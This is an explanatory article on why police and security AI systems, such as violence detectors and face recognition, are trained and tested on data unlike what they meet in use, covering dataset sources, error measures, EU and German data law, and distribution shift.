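# The gap between laboratory and operational data in AI for policing and security

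## What data are police and security AI systems built and tested on?

Police forces and security operators use artificial intelligence (AI) to match faces, scan video for fights and suspicious behaviour, find weapons in camera images and baggage scans, detect gunshots, transcribe speech and, more recently, draft and summarise text with language models. Nearly all of these systems use machine learning, in which a developer collects examples, labels each with the correct answer, and adjusts a program until its outputs agree with those answers. How well a system works in a street or station therefore depends a good deal on how closely the examples resemble what the equipment there records.

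The data used to build and test police and security AI systems often only loosely resemble the data the systems process in use. Developers work mostly with laboratory data, which they collect under controlled conditions, or with actors' performances, computer-generated scenes and videos from the web. Operational data, which come from real police or security work with its own equipment, places and people, are much harder to obtain, partly for legal reasons. Researchers call any statistical difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift, and accuracy often falls when one occurs.

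### A violence detector, from collection to deployment

Suppose a developer wants to sell a town a system that raises an alert when a street camera records a fight. The datasets in this example are real.

Developers of violence detectors can use existing datasets of acted fights or of web videos. For *A dataset for automatic violence detection in videos* (2020), Bianculli, Falcionelli and colleagues filmed 350 short clips in Italy under an agreement with the national police. Two to four amateur actors per clip punched, kicked and slapped one another, or used a plastic toy gun, a toy knife and a cane in bubble wrap. The researchers filmed every clip in the same room, in natural light, with a phone and an action camera. For *RWF-2000* (2019), Cheng, Cai and Li searched YouTube in several languages for phrases such as "real fights", downloaded the results with a program, removed irrelevant videos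 and cut the rest into 2,000 five-second clips, half of them violent. Researchers still train detectors on this set, as in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (2026).

*Efficient Human Violence Recognition for Surveillance in Real Time* introduced VioPeru, a set of clips from municipal cameras in Peru's Apurimac region. The violence in these clips happens mainly at night. People, trees and vehicles block the view, and the action can be so small in the frame that a human viewer misses it. By contrast, RWF-2000 has almost no night scenes, according to the same paper.

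Labelling adds another gap between laboratory and operational data. In both training sets, each clip has a single label, violent or non-violent. Kollias, Senadeera and colleagues (2025), in *DVD*, object that a single label doesn't separate the violent moments in a video from the peaceful ones, so they label every frame of their own dataset. But they also discarded videos in which the violence was unclear or poorly visible, and kept only the labels on which at least three of their four annotators agreed. This is a sensible way to get clean examples, but it removes the unclear scenes that street cameras record every night, which an installed system will also have to score.

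In training, the 2026 detector takes 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip and shrinks each one to 224 by 224 pixels. A figure 100 pixels tall in a full high-definition image, 1,080 pixels high, ends up about 21 pixels tall. Actors filmed on a phone from a few metres away therefore keep more detail than people fighting at the far end of a road. Developers also keep some clips out of training, called validation clips, to choose among successive versions of the model. The 2026 detector's developers chose the version that best ranked violent clips above non-violent ones in validation, and only afterwards tested across datasets, so that the test data could not influence the choice. This is a good precaution, but if the validation clips show YouTube fights by day, the developer will still pick the version that does best on that kind of footage.

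The model gives each clip a score, and the developer must set a threshold above which the system raises an alert. A threshold that seems right when half the test clips are violent can be badly wrong for a street where violence is rare. Darkness may also raise or lower scores generally, so the same threshold would trigger alerts for a different share of scenes.

Testing could reveal all of these problems, but the test data usually comes from the same pool as the training data. Cheng and colleagues held back a fifth of their clips for testing and took steps to keep clips from the same source video out of both sets at once, so near copies should not inflate the score. But the test set still contains no footage from a new town or collected in a new way.

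Once a system is deployed, its footage depends on the particular camera's height, lens and compression, and on the weather. In a doctoral dissertation on a violence detector for buses, Gallo reports that supervised trials in real service exposed failures that benchmarks rarely show, including failures on joyful celebrations and on aggressive gestures half hidden by grab poles. The consequences of an alert also vary from place to place. In the 2026 system, an alert only preserves the footage and does not authorise anyone to disclose it. Elsewhere, an alert might send an officer to respond urgently, and a false one would be much more serious.

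### Five sources of data

The system in the example used two sources of data, then had to handle a third on the street. Developers use five sources in all, and each involves trade-offs.

Researchers have the most control over data they record in a laboratory. Cheng and colleagues describe an early example, the SBU Kinect Interaction dataset, in which seven participants in 21 pairings performed eight set interactions, including pushing, punching, hugging and shaking hands. A Microsoft Kinect sensor recorded depth as well as colour, and the dataset includes the position of each person's joints. It is excellent for studying how a punch differs from a handshake, but ordinary street cameras do not measure depth, and seven people are too few to represent the public.

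Staged data are recordings of volunteers or actors performing events, sometimes at the real site. The Italian clips are staged, and they deliberately include hugs, clapping and high fives because fast, friendly movements tend to set off false alerts. *Bus Violence* is closer to actual use. It contains 1,400 clips of several people simulating thefts and fights inside a moving bus, recorded by the bus's cameras. The vehicle, vibration and camera positions are authentic, but the passengers know what is about to happen and nobody gets hurt, so the timing and force of their movements may be unrealistic.

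Synthetic data are generated by computer. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) generated 532 videos for *GTA-Crime* in the video game Grand Theft Auto 5, 270 of which show a stabbing or a shooting. They used a game because such events are rare and collecting real footage of them raises ethical problems. They placed the virtual cameras at typical surveillance heights and set the weather and time of day in a configuration file. The same file sets what happens and when, so exact labels came automatically. Every video lasts 384 frames and every attack falls between frames 192 and 288, a regularity that real footage won't have. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a gap between game footage and real footage and devote part of their work to narrowing it.

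Web-scraped datasets provide large amounts of real camera footage of real events. For *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) searched YouTube and the video-sharing site LiveLeak to assemble the UCF-Crime dataset: 1,900 surveillance videos totalling 128 hours, half of them showing one of 13 kinds of event, such as burglary, arson or assault. They excluded pranks, news reports, compilations, handheld footage and any video in which the event was not clear. The dataset therefore contains only events that uploaders thought worth posting and the researchers thought usable. The people shown are not a random sample either, as Kollias and colleagues find that violence datasets concentrate on incidents involving men. Sources can also disagree about where the footage came from. Cheng and colleagues state that surveillance cameras captured every video in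 RWF-2000 and that nobody altered them, whereas *Efficient Human Violence Recognition for Surveillance in Real Time* describes the same clips as cut and edited and reports that some are smartphone recordings.

Operational data come closest to actual use. For the VioPeru dataset, staff at three municipal security offices chose and labelled the videos, and the researchers only cut them into five-second clips. The clips include mixed resolutions, darkness and blocked views, as well as looting, vandalism and violent protest, which datasets built around fights leave out. But there are only 280 violent clips and 87 non-violent ones, all from one region of one country, and they cannot include incidents that the staff never noticed. Operational data can also be tidy. The police standard for British custody photographs, for example, prescribes even lighting and a plain grey background.

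### How to count errors

To score a system, a tester needs ground truth, which is the correct answer for each case. A false positive is an alert when no real event occurred, and a false negative is a real event that the system misses. Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases examined that contain what the system is meant to detect. The table uses invented figures for a detector that catches 90% of violent clips and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It compares results on a balanced test set with results on one day of footage from a street camera, or 17,280 five-second clips.

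| | Violent clips | Correct alerts | Missed | Non-violent clips | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 200 | 180 | 20 | 200 | 4 | 98% |
| One camera, one day | 10 | 9 | 1 | 17,270 | 345 | 2.5% |

The detector is the same in both rows. Its overall accuracy, the share of all clips it classifies correctly, even rises from 94% to 98%, and a detector that never raised an alert would score 99.9% on the street. A single accuracy figure is therefore close to useless for rare events unless it comes with the base rate.

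Face recognition has its own pair of measures. In live use, software compares passing faces with a watchlist, the set of face images it searches for. Britain's National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) sets them out as follows:

- True positive identification rate (TPIR) = searches for people in the database that return the right person ÷ all searches for people in the database.
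- False positive identification rate (FPIR) = searches for people not in the database that wrongly return someone ÷ all searches for people not in the database.

Both rates depend on the threshold, and FPIR also depends strongly on the size of the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory estimates that, as long as FPIR is small, a list ten times as long produces about ten times the FPIR and roughly the same TPIR. A system that wrongly flags one passer-by in 10,000 against a watchlist of 2,000 images would wrongly flag about one in 1,000 against 20,000 images. To interpret either rate a vendor quotes, a buyer needs to know the threshold and the list size. Neither rate gives the precision of the alerts, which also depends on how many people in the crowd are on the list.

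### Technology, scenario and operational tests

Tests differ in how they are run as well as in the data they use. Part 1 of ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems (those that recognise people by their bodies or behaviour), defines three kinds of test, roughly as follows (ISO, 2021). A technology test runs one or more algorithms on a stored collection of samples. A scenario test measures a complete system in a mock-up of its intended use, with recruited volunteers. An operational test measures the system in its actual setting, on the people it is meant for.

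The Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*, a brief for American legislators, compares the three kinds of test to checking a racing car's engine, driving the car round a test track and entering it in a race. The analogy draws attention to the driver, whose role the definitions leave implicit. When police search for a suspect's photograph, an officer reviews the candidates the software returns, and a technology test of the algorithm does not measure that officer's judgement. The source of the data does not determine the kind of test. The National Physical Laboratory recorded its volunteers during real street deployments but classes its evaluation as a technology test, because the algorithm ran afterwards on stored video.

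Operational tests are realistic, but their results are harder to interpret. ISO (2012) notes in part 6 that the people, the surroundings and the manner of use all vary in an operational test, and that the tester generally does not know the ground truth. A gate with a face reader logs how many people it accepted and how many it refused, but the log does not show which of those refused were impostors. Calculating error rates requires extra observation or a group of known test subjects. The problem is worse for the street camera, because someone would have to watch all the footage that raised no alert to count the fights it missed. The conditions of interest may also never occur during an operational test, or several may occur at once, so that testers cannot separate the effect of low sun from that of a crowd. Technology and scenario tests can isolate such effects but, unlike operational tests,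 they often exclude attempts in which a person stood badly or ignored the instructions.

### Ecological validity

A laboratory test may lack ecological validity, which is the degree to which test conditions resemble the conditions of use, so that the results carry over. The term comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who used it more narrowly. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* explains, using the example of guessing a person's age, that he meant the correlation between a cue available to the observer and the fact the observer wants to infer. If grey hair tracks age closely in a population, it has high ecological validity as a cue to age there.

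The modern sense of ecological validity is closer to another of Brunswik's ideas, representative design. Brunswik complained that psychologists carefully sampled their subjects from a population but chose the situations by hand. According to *Keep it real*, he proposed sampling situations too, keeping the mix and combinations in which they occur in life. For the violence detector, that would mean drawing hours at random from the town's cameras, including those with rain and empty pavements. *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings* divides the modern concept into participants, conditions and task, each of which should represent the real case. The Italian clips poorly represent the participants and conditions of a street at night.

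Accuracy is the score a system obtains on a given test, whereas ecological validity is a property of the test itself. A system can easily get a very high score on an unrepresentative test. Robustness is the system's ability to stay accurate when conditions change. A detector might be robust to darkness even if nobody has tested it at night, and a highly realistic test might show that a detector is bad.

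Using operational data does not guarantee a valid test either. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of self-driving cars, whose operators file crash reports with the American road safety regulator. The reports help the regulator spot failures, but a company whose cars drive more miles will file more of them, so the raw counts cannot be used to rank companies' systems. Similarly, if a police force publishes its number of correct alerts without the number of people scanned or any estimate of those missed, readers cannot tell how well its system performs.

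## Why do developers rarely get real operational data?

Police forces hold much of the operational data that developers lack. Their cameras record streets around the clock, and their case files contain photographs, messages, bank records and interviews from years of investigations. Little of this reaches the people who build AI systems. Data protection law is one obstacle, and some German states have recently loosened it. Even without legal limits, data would be hard to obtain because the events of interest are rare, labelling takes a long time, and investigations depend on secrecy.

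### Rare events and slow labelling

The street camera in the invented example above recorded ten violent five-second clips a day, out of 17,280. At that rate, collecting 1,000 violent clips, as many as RWF-2000 contains, would take 100 days and produce 2,400 hours of footage. One person watching at normal speed for eight hours a day would need 300 days to find the clips. If four annotators each checked everything, it would take 1,200 person-days.

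Shortcuts for finding relevant footage bias the data. Staff can look up the times of emergency calls and extract the footage around them, but this misses any fight that nobody reported. They can also use an existing detector to pick out likely clips, but the new dataset will then lack the kinds of violence that detector misses.

Stabbings and shootings are rarer still. A single town may never record enough of them to train a system, so a developer has to combine footage from several forces and get permission from each. Small numbers also make test results less reliable. If a developer set aside a fifth of VioPeru's 280 violent clips for testing, each miss among those 56 clips would lower the measured detection rate by almost two percentage points.

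Case files already have some labels, such as the type of offence and the outcome. But these labels record what police and courts decided, which is not always what happened. Aidinlis, Barnard-Wills and colleagues (2024), in *Between GDPR and Law Enforcement Directive in Security Research*, warn that past differences in police practice can significantly distort such records. A system trained on them might learn whom the police investigated rather than who committed crimes.

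### Secret and restricted material

Police have good reason not to share files from open investigations, since a leak could warn a suspect or damage a trial. Aidinlis and colleagues therefore limit their analysis to closed cases. This excludes cold cases, which are still open but have no leads left. Recordings from covert surveillance are difficult to reuse even after a case closes, because the people recorded may not know about them and so cannot object to a new use.

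Researchers can sometimes study sensitive data that they cannot release. Britain's National Crime Agency, for example, uses a database called ViCLAS to look for links between serious sexual offences. Researchers have tested crime linkage methods on its records, but other teams can't check the labels or try a rival method on the same cases.

The strictest limits apply to images of child sexual abuse, which most countries forbid companies and universities to possess. Developers who want to help investigators sort seized images usually have to train on substitutes. They might use legal adult pornography to teach a system to recognise sexual content, and ordinary photographs of children to teach it to estimate age. Such a system could do well on both substitutes and still fail on the images it is meant to find. Only the police, or another body legally allowed to hold the images, can test it on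 them. The developer can send the program to the police, who run it on their own computers and return only the scores.

### Which European law covers research on case files?

The European Union has two main data protection laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most uses of personal data. The Law Enforcement Directive (LED) covers uses by police and similar authorities for the "prevention, investigation, detection or prosecution of criminal offences", for carrying out criminal penalties and for protecting public security. A police force's staff records fall under the GDPR and its burglary investigations fall under the LED, but it is harder to tell which law covers research.

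Aidinlis and colleagues give the example of a police force that wants software to filter information automatically. It doesn't know whether the idea is feasible, so it joins researchers and companies in an EU-funded project. Its most useful data are in closed case files, which identify offenders, victims and their contacts, and may include their calls, photographs, locations and bank transactions. The partners must decide which law applies before anyone outside the force can work with the files.

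The LED applies only if the research serves one of the directive's purposes. Aidinlis and colleagues argue that research is too different from investigating, detecting or prosecuting crimes, or from safeguarding public security, to count as any of these. That leaves prevention, which the LED does not define. On a broad reading, prevention includes any work intended to reduce crime, such as developing a better search tool. If it means only stopping particular offences or threats, work on a prototype that may never work is too remote to qualify.

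The best support for the broad reading is Recital 27 of the LED. It states that police may need to use data from specific cases more widely, to understand criminal activity and "make links between different criminal offences detected". Recitals help lawyers interpret a law but are not binding. Article 4(3), which is binding, permits scientific use for the directive's own purposes if there are appropriate safeguards. However, Article 9(2) places research for other purposes under the GDPR, which has detailed provisions on research.

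Aidinlis and colleagues conclude that the GDPR applies by default. The LED can apply instead if "prevention" is read broadly, national law supports that reading, and the same law provides suitable safeguards. They find the case for the LED most convincing when the research links different offences. By that reasoning, a tool that links burglaries by method would have a stronger case for falling under the LED than a general transcription tool.

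The answer also depends on the country:

- Romanian law lists research among the functions of the police and expressly allows them to reuse case data for it.
- Irish law allows research under its version of the LED if the research serves a law-enforcement purpose and has safeguards.
- Belgian law requires explicit permission from an appropriate authority.
- Estonian police follow general research rules closer to the GDPR. They normally have to pseudonymise the data, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes, and they need approval from an ethics committee or the data protection authority to use sensitive data.

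A project with police partners in all four countries would therefore have to satisfy four sets of rules.

Europol, the EU's police agency, has separate rules. Since a 2022 amendment, Article 33a of the Europol Regulation has allowed the agency to use personal data in its own research and innovation projects when strictly necessary. Europol's director must authorise each project in advance. Staff work on a temporary copy in an isolated computer environment, may not use the results to make decisions about the people concerned, and must delete the copy afterwards. This helps Europol build tools, but it doesn't supply private developers with data. Europol also distributes finished tools from EU research projects free of charge, and according to Aidinlis and colleagues, European forces already use some of them to investigate organised crime and human trafficking.

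### What the choice of law changes

For researchers, the main practical difference is who can be a controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. Under the LED, only a competent authority can be one, so a university or company normally has to work as a processor, handling the data on the police's instructions under a contract. The GDPR leaves more room for the partners to be joint controllers, but each would need its own legal basis. Its Article 10 also allows data on criminal convictions and offences to be processed only under official control, unless EU or national law authorises otherwise. Aidinlis and colleagues therefore recommend that outside researchers act as processors under either law.

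Researchers often write the proposal and design the software, while the police join as future users. But the police must take formal responsibility for processing the data, and they may lack the expertise to judge what their partners propose.

Consent is also difficult to rely on. The LED does not recognise it as a legal basis, and under the GDPR a force would have to contact offenders, victims and witnesses years after a case. Those who agreed would probably differ from those who refused or could not be found, so the dataset would be biased. The GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the data's original purpose. However, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, expects researchers to consider context, the sensitivity of the data, possible consequences and safeguards. Aidinlis and colleagues advise police to identify a separate legal basis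 for the research, such as a public-interest task.

For the people in the files, Aidinlis and colleagues identify five differences:

| | GDPR | LED |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent | Processing must be lawful and fair |
| Consent | Can justify processing | Cannot justify processing |
| Amount of data | Limited to what is necessary | Not excessive |
| Sensitive data, such as ethnicity or sexual orientation | Forbidden, with ten exceptions | Allowed only where strictly necessary and in one of three situations |
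| Automated decisions | Right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision | Right to human intervention |

They conclude that the LED protects people less. That seems right for most of the table, but the difference for sensitive data is less clear, because European courts apply the strict necessity test rigorously. National law can also fill some of the gaps. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2025), an opinion on a draft police law by that German state's data protection commissioner, notes that the LED has no explicit principle of transparency but that Germany's constitution implies duties to inform people.

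Uncertainty about the law may be as much of an obstacle as the law itself. Aidinlis and colleagues warn that police may avoid research with personal data because they fear legal liability and damage to their reputation. This is plausible, but nobody has counted the projects lost this way, and Aidinlis and colleagues admit that information about how police make these decisions is very hard to obtain. Most of these researchers work for Trilateral Research, a company with experience of EU security projects, and seven such projects funded the paper. They therefore know the problem well but also have an interest in easier access to data.

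There are good reasons to keep some barriers to operational data. In 2019, Dutch police ran a project in Roermond called Sensing, which used police records and roadside sensors to score passing vehicles for possible links to pickpocketing and shoplifting gangs. Officers used the scores to decide whether to intervene. According to an Amnesty International report cited by Aidinlis and colleagues, the police also used the data to train crime-predicting algorithms. This made people driving through Roermond both potential suspects and research subjects, and the usual ethical checks on research may not apply when police treat a project as an operation.

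### Contracts with vendors

A vendor acting as a data processor may use police data only as the police instruct. It may keep one force's footage to improve a product it sells to others only if the force has a legal basis for that wider use and permits it in the contract. Partners in EU research projects usually sign a general consortium agreement, but Aidinlis and colleagues find that these agreements rarely contain enough detail about data processing to serve as the contract the law requires.

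Security measures can also keep vendors away from the data. Baden-Württemberg has signed a contract with a non-European company for a platform that searches across police databases. In the bill authorising its use, Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), the state government says that the platform will run only on police computers and that the supplier will have no independent access. This protects the people in the databases, but it also means the supplier will learn how its software fails on real records only if the police tell it.

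### European projects to share data

The EU has recognised the shortage for years. Its research programme on fighting crime and terrorism calls it the "Data Issue", defined on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, as a lack of enough good domain-specific data to train and test tools. According to CORDIS's *Data repository for security research and innovation*, the text of a 2025 call for proposals, the data that security projects obtain and prepare are also "simply lost" when the projects end. The next project then has to obtain and prepare data again.

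The EU's first major response was LAGO, which it funded through a 2021 call. LAGO's 26 listed participants set out to design a system for police, researchers and companies to share data under common rules. They chose a decentralised design, in which each organisation can keep control of its own data. An organisation can write its own licence, and the recipient must accept a usage agreement before receiving any data.

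By April 2025, LAGO had built working tools for creating, labelling and anonymising datasets, according to CORDIS's *Lessen Data Access and Governance Obstacles*. It also had first versions of tools that assess data quality and the risks of sharing, and a prototype that records transactions using Ethereum, a blockchain system. Two components that could help most with restricted data were still under development. One was a sandbox, an isolated environment in which police could test a developer's model without letting data leave their premises. The other was federated learning, in which each organisation trains a model on its own data and shares the resulting changes to the model instead of the data.

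TESSERA ("Towards the datasets for the European Security Data Space for Innovation"), a project with money from the EU's Internal Security Fund, was due to run from March 2024 to February 2026. It focused on the datasets themselves, whereas LAGO concentrated on rules and tools.

The 2025 call was then for a working repository that would build on LAGO, remain compatible with TESSERA, and cover border management, infrastructure and disaster response as well as crime and terrorism. The project could last at most about three years, and the repository had to be ready for testing at least a year before the end. The call also required a plan to maintain the repository afterwards and ways to deal with "aging" data. Cameras, phones and criminal methods change, so a repository that nobody updates would gradually become less like operational data.

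The winning project is LAGOON, with 12 partners and a coordinator near Thessaloniki in Greece. Nine of its key partners come from LAGO and three from TESSERA, according to CORDIS. Its published description gives aims but no results. As of late 2026, the EU's documented achievements were designs and tools, some unfinished, and the common repository was still a plan. Even a working repository would depend on police forces agreeing to contribute, and the legal problem that Aidinlis and colleagues describe would still apply to every case file the forces added.

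### The German laws on training data

Some German states have dealt with the legal problem by explicitly allowing their police to develop and test software on personal data. The parliament of Baden-Württemberg, where police in Mannheim have been testing cameras that analyse behaviour, passed such a law on 12 November 2025. The state's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt für Baden-Württemberg (2025), published the final text on 2 December, and the law took effect the next day.

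The new section 57a of the state's police law lets police use personal data they already hold to develop, train, test, validate and monitor IT products, which include AI systems, according to the government's explanation. The use must be necessary, "in particular" because the police need unaltered data or because anonymising or pseudonymising the data would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The police must make sure that no discriminatory algorithms develop, and their methods must be traceable as far as technically possible. They may not use data from surveillance inside homes. They can pass other data to companies and universities only if the people handling it are officials or have a formal duty of secrecy.

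The government gave two main reasons for the law. The first was legal certainty. An existing section allowed the police to use data for scientific research, but the government understood this as work separate from operational aims, and doubted that it covered practical tests of software the police intended to use. The new power avoids the question of what counts as research, at least in state law. The second reason was independence from foreign suppliers, because the government wanted the police to be able to develop their own products. It argued that AI applications in particular need "realistic training data", and that developers can often get this only from the police.

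The data protection commissioner welcomed a clear legal basis and supported letting public bodies build their own software, but objected to the word "or" between the two reasons for using identifiable data. If police can just state that they need unaltered data, they never have to consider anonymising it. The commissioner wanted this first reason deleted, so that police would always have to consider anonymisation and could reject it only if the effort was disproportionate.

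The government kept the word. In its explanation of the bill, it replied that anonymisation can be possible and affordable but still remove the context or technical structure that a system is supposed to learn. This is a serious argument, because blurring every face in a video would make it useless for testing face recognition. But the commissioner's version could probably have handled such cases if the law had defined "disproportionate effort" to include a serious loss of usefulness.

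The government's other assurances are harder to reconcile with the text. The Stuttgart branch of the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers and digital-rights campaigners, also opposed the use of unaltered data. The government answered that police could use data without anonymising them only in narrow exceptional cases, and that the law listed these cases exhaustively. But the law's phrase "in particular" normally introduces examples rather than a complete list. In the same document, the government also expected that evaluating AI systems would require unaltered test data "in many cases".

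Some criticism led to changes. The commissioner had complained that an earlier draft used different terms from the EU's AI Act and did not make clear whether it covered AI. The government brought the wording closer to the Act's and mentioned AI throughout its explanation of the law. The state's lawyers' association asked what "disproportionate effort" meant, and the government added a definition to the explanation, but not to the law. The association also wanted training data to be representative and as free of errors as possible. The explanation includes this requirement, but section 57a mentions only discriminatory algorithms and traceability. Section 57a also omits the commissioner's proposal for a formal testing and approval process involving the commissioner.

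Hamburg and Berlin have adopted similar powers. Berlin's are part of a much larger reform of its police law, which began as a 736-page draft in the summer of 2025. It passed that December after a contentious debate and took effect at Christmas, according to *Problematische Entwicklungen im Polizeirecht*, a critical commentary published by the civil-liberties group Humanistische Union.

Laws of this kind help developers who work with the police more than independent researchers. A company whose staff accept a duty of secrecy can now train a system on Baden-Württemberg's police data, but it can't publish those data for others to check its results. The laws also do nothing about rarity or labelling. The Baden-Württemberg government said it could not yet estimate what development and testing under section 57a would cost, and it expected the police to pay for them from their existing budget.

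## Why does accuracy fall when the data change?

Developers who can't get operational data train their systems on substitutes, and the systems usually make more errors in use than in testing. Accuracy falls for several separate reasons, and developers can correct some of the loss with a calculation but need new data to correct the rest.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be an input, such as a five-second clip, and y its correct label, such as "violent". The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of input and label. A distribution shift occurs when

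P_train(x, y) ≠ P_field(x, y)

where "field" means actual use. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, explain that researchers often simplify the problem by assuming that only one part of the joint distribution changes. Three such cases are common in policing.

The distribution of inputs, P(x), can change while the probability that a label is correct for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same. This happens when a town replaces its cameras, or when a detector trained on footage of daytime fights is used at night.

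The base rate, P(y), can change even when violent and peaceful clips each look the same as before. Half the clips in RWF-2000 are violent, compared with about one in 1,700 from the street camera in the invented example.

The meaning of a label can also change, which changes P(y|x). One annotator might label a man who circles a car park for ten minutes as suspicious, while another police force might assume he has lost his car. Crime records have a similar problem, because officers can record the same incident as a more or less serious offence. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation by Brantingham that imitated such choices by adding crimes to a dataset or removing them. Adding 10% noticeably changed the prediction model's parameters, but removing crimes had the same effect only when more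 than 10% were removed. Small inconsistencies in labelling may therefore do little harm.

These changes often happen together. A new camera on a dark street changes the inputs, and if nobody can tell from its images whether two people are hugging or fighting, the correct label also becomes less certain.

### Reweighting the training examples

If only the inputs have changed, a developer can give each training example a weight of P_field(x) / P_train(x), so that examples that are common in use but rare in training count for more. Suppose 95% of the training clips show daytime and 5% show night, while the street camera records equal numbers of each. Each day clip gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each night clip gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. Training then penalises errors as if half the clips had been recorded at night.

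Weighting works only if the training data include night clips. In a set of 1,000 clips, the 50 from the night would carry half the total weight, so a few unusual ones could distort the result.

Fang and colleagues prove this limit for a more general weight, P_field(x, y) / P_train(x, y), which equals the one above when only the inputs change. Multiplying the training distribution by this weight gives the field distribution wherever training examples exist. If the training data cover every kind of case that occurs in use, the expected weighted loss (the penalty for errors) in training equals the expected loss in use. If they don't, the weighted loss is always too low because it omits the cases missing from training. For example, a developer could get a reassuringly low loss for a detector that had no training on night scenes.

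They illustrate this with coloured points in a grid of four squares, where the training data cover only the left two. The reweighted classifier happened to classify the other two squares correctly in one arrangement, but failed completely in another. Their own method adds field examples from the missing squares directly to the training data, so it needs at least a few that are labelled.

A changed base rate is easier to handle because the weight becomes P_field(y) / P_train(y), so the developer only has to estimate how common violence is on the street. If the meaning of a label has changed, the developer needs field examples labelled by the people whose judgement the system is supposed to follow.

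### How large can the error in the field be?

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new setting:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

Here h is the trained classifier. ε_S(h) is its error rate on the source data, such as laboratory clips, and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the target data, such as street footage. D_S and D_T are the distributions of the source and target inputs, and H is the set of all classifiers the training method could produce.

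The term d_HΔH measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The distance is twice the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair of classifiers. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on both settings that any single classifier in H can achieve, so it is high when no one classifier suits both. The field error is therefore at most the laboratory error plus half the distance plus λ. If the laboratory error is 2%, the distance is 0.2 and λ is 3%, the field error is at most 15%.

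In practice, a developer has to estimate the distance from samples, which adds a further term that shrinks as the samples grow. The estimate doesn't require labels. Ben-David and colleagues show that a developer can measure a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. A more accurate classifier indicates a larger distance. A police force could therefore help by supplying unlabelled footage.

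The bound is an upper limit on the error in the field and doesn't predict the actual error. The distance can be as high as 2, which puts the limit above 100% and makes it useless. Even when the distance is large, the system may still work, because the inputs may differ in ways that don't affect the task. Estimating λ requires labelled field data, so a developer without any has to assume that λ is small. If "suspicious" means different things in the two settings, λ may be large, and training on source data alone is then unlikely to produce a good classifier for the field.

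The bound also covers only the overall error rate. If fights are rare, a detector that misses every one of them can still have a very low overall error rate.

### Learning the wrong pattern

Training adjusts a model to use whatever patterns predict the labels, even if they have nothing to do with the event it is meant to detect. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Suppose all the violent clips in a training set came from shaky phones and all the peaceful ones from fixed cameras. A model could separate them by camera movement alone. Such a model would do well on test clips from the same collection, but it would probably miss fights recorded by a town's fixed cameras. A model trained on GTA-Crime could similarly learn the fixed timing of the attacks.

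Shortcuts have affected tests of deepfake detectors, which try to identify images, video or sound generated or altered with AI. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, note that differences in compression and resolution confounded results on GenImage, a benchmark with millions of images. A detector could do well on it partly by recognising how the files were prepared.

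Even genuine images can differ between the laboratory and the field. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared political images from social media with images from standard research datasets. The genuine images in the research datasets included celebrity portraits and sharp portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Most of the social media images were only 720p or 480p, and many of the genuine ones were heavily compressed. A detector trained on the cleaner images could mistake compression marks for signs of forgery.

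### Why a threshold stops working

A similarity threshold gives the expected error rates only on data like those used to set it. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, tested this with mugshot-quality photographs of 12,926 Black men. They set a threshold of 0.495 on clear photographs, then reduced the search images to 14 by 14 pixels and enlarged them again, which left about five pixels between the eyes. The share of people in the database whom the system recognised as being there fell to between 0.6% and 1.7%, depending on the database. The system still correctly rejected nearly everyone who was not in the database, so a test that measured only false positives would have missed the problem.

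Changing the threshold helps, but a single image isn't enough to determine the right threshold for it. Pangelinan and colleagues also used the correct answers to choose an ideal threshold for each level of image quality. On the worst images, when this threshold correctly indicated that a person was in the database, the top match was the right person only 66–84% of the time, because the blurring had removed information that no threshold could restore.

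Poor image quality can increase or reduce false positives. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, degraded computer-generated faces and searched for them in a database of 167 faces with a fixed threshold. Blur and low resolution increased misses, and false positives were generally most common near the original quality. But low contrast or excessive brightness could also produce many false positives. According to *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), severe blur or very low resolution can increase them too. The effect probably depends on the software and on how the image is degraded, so a police force can't assume that poor images will produce fewer false positives.

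Synthetic data can also lead a developer to choose the wrong threshold. Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, studied checks that compare a traveller's face with a passport photograph. The goal was a false match rate of 0.1%, meaning the system would accept one in 1,000 comparisons between different people. One synthetic dataset gave a threshold of 0.492 and another gave 0.640.

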